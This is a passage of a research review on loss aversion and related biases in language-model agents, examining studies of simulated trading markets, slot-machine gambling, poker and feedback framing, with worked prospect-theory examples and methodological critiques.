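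An estimate of λ therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt. Adding one abstract, with an instruction to rely on it, raised GPT-4o's λ by 0.70, whereas the estimates for seven of the nine models in Marks and Vollberg's lotteries were within 0.16 of each other. The comparison is rough because the two experiments measured λ differently, but it suggests that changing the prompt can matter more than changing the model. To learn how an agent will treat losses, developers should test it with the instructions, client profile and documents it will have at work, and repeat the test when these change.

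## Simulated markets and the selling of winners and losers

An agent that trades has an obvious reference point, the price it paid for each holding. A share bought at $100 and now worth $80 is a loss by that standard, even if the prompt never mentions losses. Researchers can therefore use simulated markets, in which language models buy and sell over many periods, to test whether earlier prices affect a model's decisions. Most of these tests look for the disposition effect, the tendency to sell assets that have risen since purchase more readily than assets that have fallen.

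Malberg and colleagues credit the idea of the disposition effect to Shefrin and Statman, who in 1985 separated it from tax motives and attributed it to the reluctance to realise losses that prospect theory describes. Later authors often treat the effect as a sign of loss aversion, but it can easily arise without loss aversion.

### Measuring the effect

The usual measure compares two selling rates:

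disposition effect = gains sold / (gains sold + gains kept) − losses sold / (losses sold + losses kept)

Suppose an investor has 40 chances to sell a share that has risen and takes 6, and has 50 chances to sell a share that has fallen and takes 5. She sells 15 per cent of her gains and 10 per cent of her losses, so the disposition effect is 5 percentage points. Counting sales alone would be misleading, because after a good year most of the shares an investor could sell are winners.

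Some researchers divide the two rates instead of subtracting them, which gives 1.5 in this example. An investor with no disposition effect has a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. A result of 0.06 is therefore close to no effect if it is a difference, but a strong effect in the opposite direction if it is a ratio.

### Why loss aversion alone doesn't produce it

Suppose an investor bought a share at $100, and it is now equally likely to rise or fall by $10, so selling and holding have the same expected value. The table shows how much more subjective value selling gives than holding for two investors who measure gains and losses from the purchase price. The first is loss-averse, with a λ of 2.25 and a value function that is straight on either side of that price. The second has no loss aversion (a λ of 1) but has diminishing sensitivity (an exponent of 0.88).

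| Current price | Advantage of selling, loss aversion only | Advantage of selling, diminishing sensitivity only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $120 | 0 | +0.19 |
| $105 | +3.13 | +0.76 |
| $95 | +3.13 | −0.76 |
| $80 | 0 | −0.19 |

The loss-averse owner wants to sell when the next move could take the price across $100, whether she has a small gain or an equally small loss. Further from the purchase price, she is indifferent. She would show a disposition effect only if her fallen shares happened to be further from their purchase prices than her risen ones. The second owner sells both winners and keeps both losers. Prospect theory can therefore explain the disposition effect, but in this example the explanation comes from the curvature of the value function, not from λ.

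If the recent models that mostly followed expected value in Marks and Vollberg's lotteries do the same when they trade, they should show almost no disposition effect.

Beliefs about prices can also produce the effect. An investor who expects prices to return to earlier levels has a reason to sell what has risen and keep what has fallen, whatever she paid. People may also enjoy closing a trade at a profit, or dislike admitting a mistake. Some investors sell winners to rebalance. If an investor wants 60 per cent of her money in shares and a rally takes her well above that, she has to sell some winners to get back to 60 per cent.

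Malberg and colleagues address one of these complications in their test for the disposition effect. They tell a model that it owns two assets, one up and one down by between 10 and 50 per cent, and ask which it would rather sell. Then they swap the winner and the loser and ask again. The swap rules out a preference for one particular asset as the explanation, but a model that predicted a price reversal would still appear to show the effect.

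### Selling at a gain when the true value is known

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, report a pronounced disposition effect among language models trading in simulated markets. They used 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Some markets had 20 agents that all ran on the same model, and others had 24 agents split evenly between two models. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares, then traded for 20 periods after three practice rounds. In every period, it wrote its plans, forecast the price and submitted orders.

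A share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, for an average of 0.7. Cash earned 5 per cent interest, so 14 units of cash also earned 0.7. At the end, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. A share was therefore worth 14 throughout, and the experimenters stated this in the prompt.

Ouyang and Sui recorded whether each agent offered to sell more shares than it offered to buy, and whether the latest price was above the average price it had paid. In the simplest comparison, agents with a gain were 5.0 percentage points more likely to be net sellers. Statistical adjustments reduced the difference to between 1.6 and 3.9 points.

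This result has a serious flaw, because an agent that ignored purchase prices could still produce it. The agents never bought their first four shares, and Ouyang and Sui assigned those shares a purchase price of 14, the same as their true value. Until an agent buys more shares, it therefore has a gain exactly when the share is overpriced, which is a good time to sell. Selling at 17 brings in cash that earns 0.85 per period, while a share pays an average of 0.7 per period and 14 at the end. Keeping the share makes sense only if the agent expects to sell it at a high price later.

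Later purchases have little effect on this. If an agent buys two more shares at 16, its average purchase price rises to 14.67. But the market rounds prices down to whole numbers whenever trades take place, so the lowest price that counts as a gain is still 15. That would change only if the agent doubled its holding by buying at 16.

The statistical adjustments don't remove the problem. Some of them take out average differences between agents, periods and simulations, but the price still moves within each simulation. Adjusting for the agents' price forecasts does help. It reduced the simplest estimate from 5.0 to 1.6 points (on slightly different samples), which suggests that many agents with a gain sold because they expected the share to do badly. With all the other adjustments in place, though, it reduced the estimate only from 3.9 to 3.3 points.

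Price forecasts also leave out dividends. Suppose two agents both expect the price to stay the same, one when it is 17 and the other when it is 13. The average dividend is 4.1 per cent of the price for the first agent and 5.4 per cent for the second. If cash earns 5 per cent, the first should sell and the second should buy.

A better comparison would be between agents in the same market and period. They all see the same price, so any overpricing would cancel out, leaving the effect of having paid different amounts. A new experiment could go further and tell half the agents that their first shares had cost 10 and the other half 18.

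It is also unclear whether the agents considered purchase prices at all. The published prompt template lists an agent's cash, number of shares and latest trades, but no purchase price for the shares it was given. Ouyang and Sui write that the bias persists across all their models, but their estimates pool the models. In the market that contained only DeepSeek V3 agents, the price hardly ever moved away from 14, so those agents could rarely have held shares at a gain.

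Ouyang and Sui also had DeepSeek score the agents' notes for signs of 20 patterns of thinking, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the price was above 14, the score for the disposition effect in the agents' reflections was 0.060 higher, while the score for loss aversion was 0.038 lower. Both scores should have risen if loss aversion were behind the selling. However, the disposition-effect score has the same flaw as the trading result. The scoring rules gave half a point for wanting to lock in profits, so a sensible decision to sell an overpriced share could earn it.

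### Agents that sell their losers

Two other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, Yee and Koh (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku under six persona prompts. One experiment measured λ by offering the models coin flips with a possible loss of $100. The other asked them about selling from a portfolio and measured the disposition effect as a ratio. Yee and Koh put the human ratio at 1.6, slightly above the 1.5 they cite from a study of 10,000 accounts at a discount broker.

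The table shows each model's results under a "rational" persona and its highest value under a persona meant to induce the bias.

| Model | λ, rational persona | λ, highest | Disposition ratio, rational persona | Disposition ratio, highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.18 | 2.85 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.12 | 3.00 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.90 | 2.60 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
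| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.46 | 2.10 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

A ratio of 1 means no bias, and Yee and Koh's own statistical plan treats it that way. At 0.06, a model sells losers about 17 times as readily as winners, which is a large bias in the opposite direction from the human one. Yee and Koh nevertheless describe the ratios as "near-zero disposition effects". *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models*, Yee and Sharma's conference version of the same work, likewise presents ratios of 0.01 to 0.21 as a sign that models are less biased than people.

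The direction of the result needs checking, because Yee and Koh describe the disposition effect in one of their test questions as a reluctance to sell winners, which is the reverse of what it means. If the same confusion affected the calculation, the models might have been selling winners. Other researchers could settle this with the code and raw results that Yee and Koh have released.

Assuming the ratios aren't inverted, Yee and Koh's explanation for them doesn't work. They suggest that models lack the emotional attachment that makes people hold on to losing investments. Without that attachment, a model would have no reason to favor selling either winners or losers, so its ratio should be about 1.

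The models' forecasts are a better explanation. In a separate experiment with the same rational persona, the models expected recent returns to continue in part, giving the latest trend a weight between 0.43 and 0.54. An agent that expects trends to continue will sell assets that have fallen. Selling them might be the right choice here, because Yee and Koh gave their simulated assets different average growth rates. If the portfolio questions used those assets, one that had fallen was more likely to have a low average growth rate.

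The baseline isn't neutral either, because the rational persona is told to act as an investor who decides by expected value. A λ of 1.12 therefore partly shows that GPT-4o mini can follow that instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.90 is harder to understand, since the same model mostly chose by expected value in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. Yee and Koh emphasise a rise in λ from 1.12 to 3.00, but both figures come from GPT-4o mini, which had the largest change of the four models.

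Strong loss aversion in gambles evidently doesn't guarantee a human-like disposition effect. A λ of 3.00 is higher than the 1992 students' 2.25, yet GPT-4o mini's highest disposition ratio was only 0.21, so it sold losers almost five times as readily as winners. Both values presumably come from the loss-averse persona, an investor who wants to protect capital and finds losses especially painful. Such an investor could reasonably sell a falling asset to avoid losing more.

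Yee and Koh nevertheless argue that one trait governs both tasks, because agents with a higher λ in the gambles also had a higher disposition ratio (correlation 0.42). They pooled all the models and personas to calculate this. Suppose that every agent with the rational persona had a λ of 1.12 and a ratio of 0.06, and every agent with the loss-averse persona had 3.00 and 0.21. The correlation would be perfect, even though agents with the same persona wouldn't differ at all. The 0.42 could therefore just mean that the persona prompt changed the answers in both tasks. Researchers would need to compare many models under the same prompt to find a trait that belongs to the model.

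Agents also sold losers in a second experiment, *Too Smart to be Human* (Garcia, 2026). Over 3,859 trades in a 252-day simulation, they behaved as if they had a stop-loss rule, which sells a holding once it has fallen by a set amount. Garcia lists this under "No Loss Aversion", but the behaviour doesn't rule out loss aversion, because the loss-averse owner in the earlier example also wants to sell after a small loss. Garcia's presentation doesn't give the rates at which agents sold winners and losers, so the size of the effect is unclear.

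*Online Appendix 1* appears to describe the same experiment. GPT-4.1 mini made the trading decisions for 96 agents with six personas, such as a follower of social media trends and a buyer of dividend stocks. The agents could trade four shares named after real companies, but the prices moved randomly, all with the same small upward drift.

Agents that researched a share saw a signal of its recent price momentum, rated from "noise" to "strong". A share that has fallen since purchase will often have negative momentum, so an agent that followed the signals would sell many losers without considering what it had paid. The prices were random, so the signals had no predictive value, but the agents had no obvious way to know that. One persona was explicitly a momentum trader. Reporting the selling rates for each persona, with momentum held constant, would show whether there was any stop-loss behaviour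 apart from momentum trading.

### Comparing the three results

In each experiment, the agents had a possible reason to sell that had nothing to do with the purchase price.

| Experiment | Reported behaviour | Another reason for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ouyang and Sui | More selling at a gain | The share was usually overpriced |
| Yee and Koh | Far more selling of losers, if the ratio is right | The models expected trends to continue |
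| Garcia | Selling of losers, as with a stop-loss rule | The agents saw momentum signals |

These reasons could explain the conflicting results without any difference in how the models treat losses. Differences between the models are a less likely explanation, because Ouyang and Sui's experiment and Yee and Koh's both used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The instructions don't clearly explain the conflict either, because Ouyang and Sui's prompt told the agent to be rational and maximise profit, much like Yee and Koh's rational persona.

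All three studies use the models' training text to explain their results, but in opposite ways. Ouyang and Sui argue that models copy the human biases in the text, while Garcia, like Yee and Koh, argues that they follow its advice. "Cut your losses" is common advice. But none of the experiments varied the training text, and since it could explain either result, citing it doesn't help much in choosing between them.

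A decisive experiment would change only the purchase price and tell agents that every asset has the same expected return, so that neither trends nor reversals matter. To isolate loss aversion, researchers could vary how far the current price is from the purchase price. Loss aversion should matter most when the next price move could turn a gain into a loss or a loss into a gain. Diminishing sensitivity would make agents sell winners and keep losers even when the next move could not reach the purchase price.

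### Telling a whole market to be loss-averse

Ouyang and Sui also tested instructions that strengthened or weakened one pattern of thinking in every agent. Without these instructions, their market measure averaged 16.96. They don't state the unit, but it is almost certainly the average share price, since they compare it with the true value of 14. When the instruction strengthened loss aversion, the average fell to 14.09, which removed nearly all the overpricing. This was the lowest of the 40 averages, below those for instructions to ignore trends or focus on fundamental value.

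The likely reason is that agents that are more averse to losses offer less for a risky share, and the price in this market started too high. If it had started below 14, the same instruction might have pushed it further from the true value. Lower demand can correct a bubble even if no agent gets better at valuing shares. Because every agent received the instruction, the experiment can't show whether a single loss-averse agent would have earned more or less than its rivals.

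Telling the agents to be less loss-averse had no detectable effect, with an average of 16.80. They may have had little loss aversion to start with. But the published statistics imply a margin of error of about plus or minus 2, which is large compared with the original overpricing of about 3, so the experiment could have missed a substantial effect.

### Agents designed to be loss-averse

Some simulations instruct their agents to be loss-averse, usually to make them resemble human investors. Such simulations can show whether a model follows that instruction, but not whether it is loss-averse by default.

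Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, gave 32 agents different combinations of four traits, including loss aversion. The agents traded five American stocks at their 2024 prices. Each agent used a trading style based on either price patterns or company accounts, and decided every ten trading days whether to switch to the other. Li and colleagues predicted that loss-averse agents would stick with their style after losses, and tested this with four models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek's chat model.

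The prediction held for all four models. When a loss-averse agent and a neutral agent were paired at random, the loss-averse one had the higher score between 76 and 84 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The other traits had much less reliable effects. Telling agents to follow the crowd made a significant difference only for Qwen2.5-72B, and telling them to respond to mispricing made no significant difference for any model.

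But the score doesn't isolate a response to losses. An agent earns points when it keeps its style after a period with a lower return than the one before, even if the return only fell from a 5 per cent gain to a 3 per cent gain. An agent that never switches therefore earns every available point, whether or not it is loss-averse. The loss-averse persona may have made agents more reluctant to change anything. Comparing how often they switched after actual losses and after gains would distinguish this reluctance from loss aversion.

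The prediction is also debatable, because a loss-averse investor might abandon a losing style to avoid further losses. Sticking with it is closer to the disposition effect. Both loss aversion and the disposition effect differ from loss chasing, which means raising the stakes to win the money back. Li and colleagues' persona prompts described each trait's "decision tendencies" in trading, so the agents may have followed that description rather than working out what a loss-averse investor would do.

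Designers also have to decide what counts as a loss. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) describes agents that imitate loss aversion measured either from the purchase price or from a past peak. The language model decides whether to buy or sell, and fixed rules set the price and quantity of the order. The two reference points can classify the same sale differently. If an agent buys a share at $100 and sells it at $120 after it peaked at $150, it has sold a winner relative to the purchase price but a loser relative to the peak. The usual measure of the disposition effect uses only the purchase price, so it would misclassify this sale if the agent measured losses from the peak.

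## Repeated gambling with a changing balance

When an agent gambles repeatedly, wins and losses change its balance and can affect its next choice even if the odds stay the same. Its reference point may stay at its starting balance or move to its current one. After a loss, which of these it uses can change whether it takes the next bet.

Suppose an agent started with $100 and has $60 left. It can stop, or take an even bet of $40 that would leave it with $100 or $20. The table shows the value of each choice with an exponent of 0.88, a λ of 2.25 and no probability weighting.

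| Reference point | Value of stopping | Value of betting | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting balance, $100 | −57.8 | −53.2 | Bet |
| Current balance, $60 | 0 | −16.1 | Stop |

An agent that still measures gains and losses from $100 compares a certain loss of $40 with an even chance of losing $80 or nothing. As in the Israeli-pound problems, λ cancels out, and diminishing sensitivity makes the gamble more attractive than the certain loss. An agent that measures from $60 faces an even chance of winning or losing $40, and it refuses if λ is above 1.

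Loss chasing is therefore evidence of diminishing sensitivity and a reference point that has stayed at an earlier balance, not of a high λ. If the reference point moves with the balance, a high λ makes an agent more likely to stop gambling.

Some betting rules have no reference point. *KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark for long sequences of bets, describes the Kelly criterion, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth and so the long-run growth rate of capital. If a bet wins with probability p and pays a profit of r per dollar staked, the rule is to stake this share of the current balance:

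p − (1 − p)/r

Kelly bettors stake nothing on a fifty-fifty bet at even odds. When a favourable bet comes up repeatedly, they stake the same share of their balance each time, so they bet fewer dollars after a loss, whereas loss chasers increase their bets.

### Six models at a slot machine

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), Lee, Shin and colleagues had six models play a simulated slot machine. Each game started with $100 and ended when the model stopped or went bankrupt. Each bet had a 30 per cent chance of returning three times the stake, so the average loss was 10 cents per dollar staked. The Kelly share is negative, so a Kelly bettor wouldn't play.

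In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose its own bet, from $5 to $100. The researchers also tested every combination of five short additions to the prompt: an instruction for the model to set its own target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a suggestion that a hidden pattern might exist, the payout, and the chance of winning.

In a second task, the investment game, the model could leave with its money or choose among three gambles that lose money on average. These ranged from an even chance of a small profit to a 10 per cent chance of a large one. Some prompts told the model to set a target. The table shows how often each model went bankrupt.

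| Model | Slot machine, $10 stakes | Slot machine, own stakes | Investment game, no target | Investment game, own target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 21.3% | 16.1% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6.3% | 5.9% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 51.4% | 67.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 21.4% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 7.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | 10.6% | 10.9% |

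The slot-machine comparison exaggerates the effect of choice, because a model with a fixed $10 stake needs at least ten rounds to lose $100. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a control in which the fixed stake equalled the maximum that models choosing their own stakes could bet. The models that chose their stakes still went bankrupt more often. With a limit of $70, Gemini 2.5 Flash went bankrupt in 62 per cent of games when it chose its stakes and 20 per cent when the stake was fixed at $70, although its average stake was lower when it chose.

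A further experiment with Llama helps to explain this result.

| Who sets the stake | Went bankrupt | Average stake | Average rounds | Bet again after first loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed at $70 | 2% | $67.80 | 1.0 | 18% |
| Llama, once per game, up to $70 | 5% | $36.60 | 1.9 | 45% |
| Llama, every round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 15.9 | 100% |
| Llama, every round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 15.1 | 100% |

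Llama went bankrupt most often in the condition with the lowest average stake, because it kept playing for much longer. After losing $70, a player with a fixed stake has to risk the last $30 to continue, while a player who can change the stake can bet $5. Lee and colleagues conclude that variable betting causes bankruptcy by allowing the model to chase losses. But a losing game tends to ruin anyone who plays long enough, even without raising their stakes. So the bankruptcy rates are good evidence that the models kept playing, but weaker evidence that they chased losses.

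### Stakes after a loss

Lee and colleagues measured loss chasing by how much a model increased the share of its balance that it bet after a loss, counting any decrease as zero. After a single loss, the average increase was 58 per cent when models chose how much to bet and 10 per cent when they didn't.

This share can rise even if the stake stays the same. If a model with a balance of $100 bets $20, loses, and bets $20 again, the share goes from 20 to 25 per cent, which counts as a rise of 25 per cent. With a constant stake of $37, the rise would be 59 per cent. Four of the six models had average stakes of roughly $20, so repeated stakes probably explain part of the 58 per cent but not all of it. Lee and colleagues recognise the problem and describe the measure as exposure to risk after a loss, not purely as escalation.

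Counting falls as zero also inflates the result, because a model that picked its stakes at random would appear to raise them after both losses and wins. The average rise after a win was 28 per cent. Comparing the dollar stakes before and after each win or loss, with falls included, would give a clearer answer.

Prospect theory also predicts how much a loss chaser will bet. A win on this machine brings a profit of twice the stake, so an agent that is $40 down can get back to $100 by betting $20. With the parameters from the opening example and a reference point of $100, that bet is worth −57.8, almost the same as stopping, because the machine's poor odds offset the appeal of breaking even. Probability weighting could make betting more attractive than stopping, since the 1992 estimates give the 70 per cent chance of a further loss a weight of only about 59 per cent. If the models are trying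 to recover their starting balance, many of their bets should be close to half of what they have lost.

Lee and colleagues also compared the activations of the two open models, Llama and Gemma, in rounds with unusually bold bets and rounds with unusually cautious ones, and used the difference as a steering vector. Adding the vector raised the share of the balance that the models staked, and removing it lowered the share by 5.2 percentage points for Llama and 3.7 for Gemma. Researchers can therefore adjust how boldly the models bet, but the vector doesn't isolate a response to losses.

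### Recovering losses and setting new targets

The models' written explanations give more direct evidence about the reference point. In the investment game, GPT-4o mini had $70 left when it cited the need to recover from its previous loss and set a target of $100. Claude 3.5 Haiku, with $66 left, also set a target of at least $100. In these examples, at least, the reference point was still the starting balance.

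Lee and colleagues measured how common such language was by searching the slot-machine explanations for expressions such as "recover", "win back" and "recoup". In five of the six models, these appeared 4.8 to 17.7 percentage points more often after losses when the model chose its own stakes. But no human checked whether the search had classified the explanations correctly, and a model can mention recovery without chasing losses. In one published example, GPT-4.1 mini wrote that raising bets to recover faster could use up its funds. In another, it recommended a $5 bet, the smallest possible, to recover gradually.

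Models also raised their targets. After reaching $200 in one investment game, GPT-4o mini set a new target of at least $500. Using a broad definition of a target, Lee and colleagues found that models raised theirs in nearly half of the games with a target-setting prompt, compared with 11 to 17 per cent of the other games. When they counted only explicitly stated targets, the rates were 25 to 37 per cent with the prompt and about zero without it. The low rate without the prompt is unsurprising, because a model can't raise a target it never stated.

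Raising a target after a win differs from loss chasing but can have a similar effect. If the agent treats the target as its reference point, any balance below it counts as a loss. Diminishing sensitivity to losses then encourages gambling, even when the agent has more money than it started with.

An agent without any bias can also go bankrupt because it is trying to reach a target. Every bet loses money on average, so the average final balance can't be more than the starting $100, and an agent that plays until it has either $200 or nothing will go bankrupt at least half the time. High-variance bets also make sense for such an agent, because they let it reach a distant target with fewer of these unfavourable bets. Among complete answers from the two GPT models, the share choosing the riskiest gamble rose from about 5 per cent without a target to at least 20 per cent with one.

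### Is "addiction" the right word?

Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" to mean losing control of bet size, chasing losses and raising goals during play, all of which clinicians look for in people who gamble. They say they aren't claiming that models experience craving or withdrawal. A diagnosis in people also requires the problem to persist and cause distress or impairment, whereas each of these games started afresh. "Persistent betting in a losing game" would describe the results more accurately.

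The prompts also encouraged this behaviour. The basic version described a slot machine at a casino but gave the model no reason to value the money it kept. It showed the initial $100 beside the current balance in every round, making the starting balance an obvious reference point. The hint about a hidden pattern gave the model a reason to keep playing, although the outcomes were random.

Across four of the models, when they chose their own stakes, the bankruptcy rate rose from 11.5 per cent with none of the five prompt additions to 59 per cent with all of them. In the control with equal betting limits, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini never went bankrupt with the basic prompt. With all five additions, a $70 limit and a free choice of stake, they went bankrupt in 40 and 56 per cent of games, respectively.

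Stating the odds helped only a little once the researchers accounted for the number of additions. It helped more to state that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping at once would maximise expected value. When the models chose their own stakes, this reduced bankruptcies from 32 to 2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15 per cent to zero for Gemma. Llama still went bankrupt in 47 per cent of games, down from 82 per cent, so the lack of a clear instruction doesn't fully explain its behaviour.

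Lee and colleagues tested whether the models were imitating gamblers by adding an example game to the prompt, in which the player either bet cautiously or kept raising the stakes. The escalating example clearly increased bankruptcies in only one of six comparisons, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They conclude that imitation explains little of the effect. But a model can act like a gambler because the prompt places it in a casino, even if it does not copy an example. Describing the same bets as a company's spending decisions would help to test this.

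All six models are old or small by current standards, so their bankruptcy rates are a poor guide to how today's best models would play.

### Rich and poor personas

In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) gave GPT-4.1 different starting balances, but also different instructions. The model could play one of three slot machines for up to 50 rounds without being told the odds. One machine paid back as much as was bet on average, one paid back less, and one became more likely to pay out after each loss.

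| Persona | Starting balance | Instruction | Average rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rich | $10,000 | Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk | 1.1 |
| Middle-income | $500 | Achieve steady growth while managing risk | 7.8 |
| Poor | $50 | Take calculated risks to improve its finances | 37.4 |

Dubedy argues that the poor persona kept playing because it saw itself as being in a loss, as prospect theory would predict. The instructions are a simpler explanation. The rich persona was told to avoid unnecessary risk, and in about nine out of ten sessions it stopped without betting, before any wins or losses could have influenced it.

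The bet sizes don't settle the question either. The poor persona bet $6.74 on average, or 13.5 per cent of its starting balance, compared with 4.5 per cent for the middle-income persona, but the same dollar bet is a larger share of a smaller balance. Giving all three balances the same instruction would separate the effect of wealth from that of being told to take risks.

GPT-4.1 also seems to have learned little from playing. The poor persona's ratings of the game's risk hardly changed over the rounds. On a fairness scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4.1 gave the break-even machine an average of 60 and the losing machine 54, although their chances of winning were 50 and 35 per cent. An agent may keep playing a losing game simply because it doesn't notice that the odds are against it.

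### Running low on chips in poker

In a July 2026 experiment, Rong, Huang and colleagues had six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, play Texas Hold'em poker (*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*). Players normally started with 1,000 chips, but in some games one player had only 500 or 100. The researchers recorded how often that player chose to enter a hand and how often it raised the bet before the first shared cards appeared.

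Most models entered fewer hands when they had fewer chips. GPT-5.4 still entered many hands but raised less often when it had only 100 chips, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. Rong and colleagues conclude that the models did not make a reckless "last stand" when they were running out of chips.

This doesn't rule out loss chasing, because the prompt described only the current hand. It didn't include the player's starting chip count or any earlier losses. A model with 100 chips could compare its stack with the others' larger ones, but it had no earlier balance to try to recover. The slot-machine prompt, by contrast, included both the starting balance and the results so far.

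Good poker strategy also depends on the size of the stack, and the prompt told the models to take this into account. In another test, the researchers gave every player 1,000 chips, so nobody started behind, and raised the big blind, a forced bet that sets the minimum stakes. Most models became more cautious as the blind rose from 10 to 200 chips. The models with short stacks may therefore have been responding to how many forced bets their chips could cover, rather than to being behind.

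### Judging several rounds together

How often an agent checks its results can also affect how much risk it takes. An investor who checks share prices every day sees many more losses than one who checks once a year. If she is loss-averse and judges each day separately, she will find shares less attractive. Economists call this myopic loss aversion.

The economists Gneezy and Potters tested this idea in 1997. In each round, participants received some money and chose how much of it to bet. They had a one-in-three chance of winning 2.5 times their stake and otherwise lost it. One group chose a bet and saw the result every round. The other chose a bet for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result. The second group bet more.

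The table shows why loss aversion could cause this difference, assuming a stake of $100 per round and a straight value function.

| How the agent judges the bets | Average profit | Chance of a loss | Bets if λ is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One round alone | $16.67 | 67% | 1.25 |
| Three rounds together | $50 | 30% | 1.56 |

An agent with a λ of 1.4 would refuse a single round but accept three together, while one with a λ of 1.1 would accept either. Most of the recent models in Marks and Vollberg's lotteries had a λ below 1.2 and nearly straight value functions, so they shouldn't show the effect.

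*Myopic Loss Aversion (MLA) Revisited*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University (Wang, 2025), repeated the experiment with people and with agents based on DeepSeek's models. Both groups took less risk when feedback was frequent, which is the usual pattern. The pattern became less clear when people could consult DeepSeek as an adviser. Those who accepted its advice became more inclined to stick with their existing choices, while those who rejected it took more risk when feedback was frequent, the opposite of myopic loss aversion.

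The result for the DeepSeek agents is suggestive, but it comes from a single model family and a well-known experiment that the models may have learned about in training. The design also changes two things at once, since participants who see results more often also make decisions more often. *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion* (2026) separated these factors in two studies of people and found that the frequency of decisions was responsible for the effect. In *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024) set out to retest the effect in people because recent evidence suggested that it occurs only in highly artificial settings.

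Reacting to the latest result could also produce the DeepSeek pattern. A single round loses money two-thirds of the time, while three rounds combined lose money less than a third of the time. An agent that bet less after every loss would therefore cut its bets more often when it saw each round separately, even if it had no loss aversion (λ = 1).

*Large language models capable of distinguishing between single and repeated gambles* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, like people, took more risk when they would play a gamble many times than when they would play it once. Loss aversion could explain this, but so could a simple rule of avoiding gambles that are likely to end in an overall loss.

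### Learning from wins and losses

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, found that two older models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, reacted too strongly to the latest result. In each task, the models chose between the same two options 100 times. They didn't know the odds, but after each choice they saw what both options had paid. In two of the tasks, the safe option always paid zero.

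| Risky option | Average payoff | Models choosing it | People choosing it | Agent that copies the last winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% chance of +1, 10% chance of −10 | −0.1 | 74–90% | 71% | 90% |
| 90% chance of −1, 10% chance of +10 | +0.1 | 14–49% | 28% | 10% |

In the first task, the models usually accept a bet with a rare but large loss, so they appear not to care enough about losses. In the second, they usually refuse a favourable bet that loses a little most of the time, so they appear loss-averse. No single λ explains both results well. A rule of choosing whichever option paid more in the last round does explain both well, and it matched between 78 and 91 per cent of the models' choices on average across all four tasks, compared with 67 per cent of people's.

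After a large loss of 10 on the risky option, the models mostly avoided it in the next round but had largely returned to it by the round after that. People's reactions lasted longer and followed a more complicated pattern. Listing all the earlier results in the prompt helped Gemini in some tasks, but neither model consistently chose the option with the higher average payoff. An agent that behaves this way would be badly suited to an investment that makes small, regular profits and occasionally crashes.

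*Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models judged options relative to the alternatives that appeared beside them. The reference point in this case is the other option's payoff rather than the model's balance. For example, a payoff of 10 may look poor next to 15, while a payoff of 5 looks good next to 2. A model that remembers only these comparisons may later choose the 5 over the 10.

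Newer reasoning models may learn better. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, GPT-5.1 chose well when given lists of past payoffs, but that experiment did not test how a model responds to its own wins and losses.

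## What loss aversion would cost an agent that controls money

Loss aversion costs an agent money on average when it makes the agent turn down bets with positive expected value. The size of the cost depends on λ, which bets are available, and whether the agent judges them one at a time.

### The cost of refusing a good bet

Take an even chance of gaining G or losing L, and assume a straight value function and no probability weighting. The bet's expected value is (G − L)/2, so an agent that cares only about expected value accepts when G is larger than L. A loss-averse agent values the bet at

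(G − λL)/2

and refuses it when G is below λL. Its mistakes are therefore the bets with a gain between L and λL. The best of these has a gain just under λL, so a single refusal can cost at most

(λ − 1)L/2

When a 50/50 bet could lose $100, an agent with a λ of 1.1 will refuse bets that would earn up to $5 on average, and an agent with a λ of 2.25 will refuse bets that would earn up to $62.50. An agent with a λ below 1 will accept some bets that lose money on average. At 0.88, GPT-4o mini's value in the lottery experiments, it would risk $100 to win $89, for an average loss of $5.50.

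The average cost is lower than the maximum and depends on the bets. Suppose every bet risks $100 and the possible gains are spread evenly between $0 and $300.

| λ | Smallest gain accepted | Expected profit per bet offered | Share of possible profit forgone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $100 | $33.33 | 0% |
| 1.1 | $110 | $33.25 | 0.25% |
| 1.5 | $150 | $31.25 | 6.25% |
| 2.25 | $225 | $20.31 | 39% |
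| 3 | $300 | $0 | 100% |

The cost rises with the square of λ − 1, because a higher λ makes the agent refuse more good bets and also better ones. At λ = 1.1, which is typical of recent models, the agent refuses only bets that are barely worth taking.

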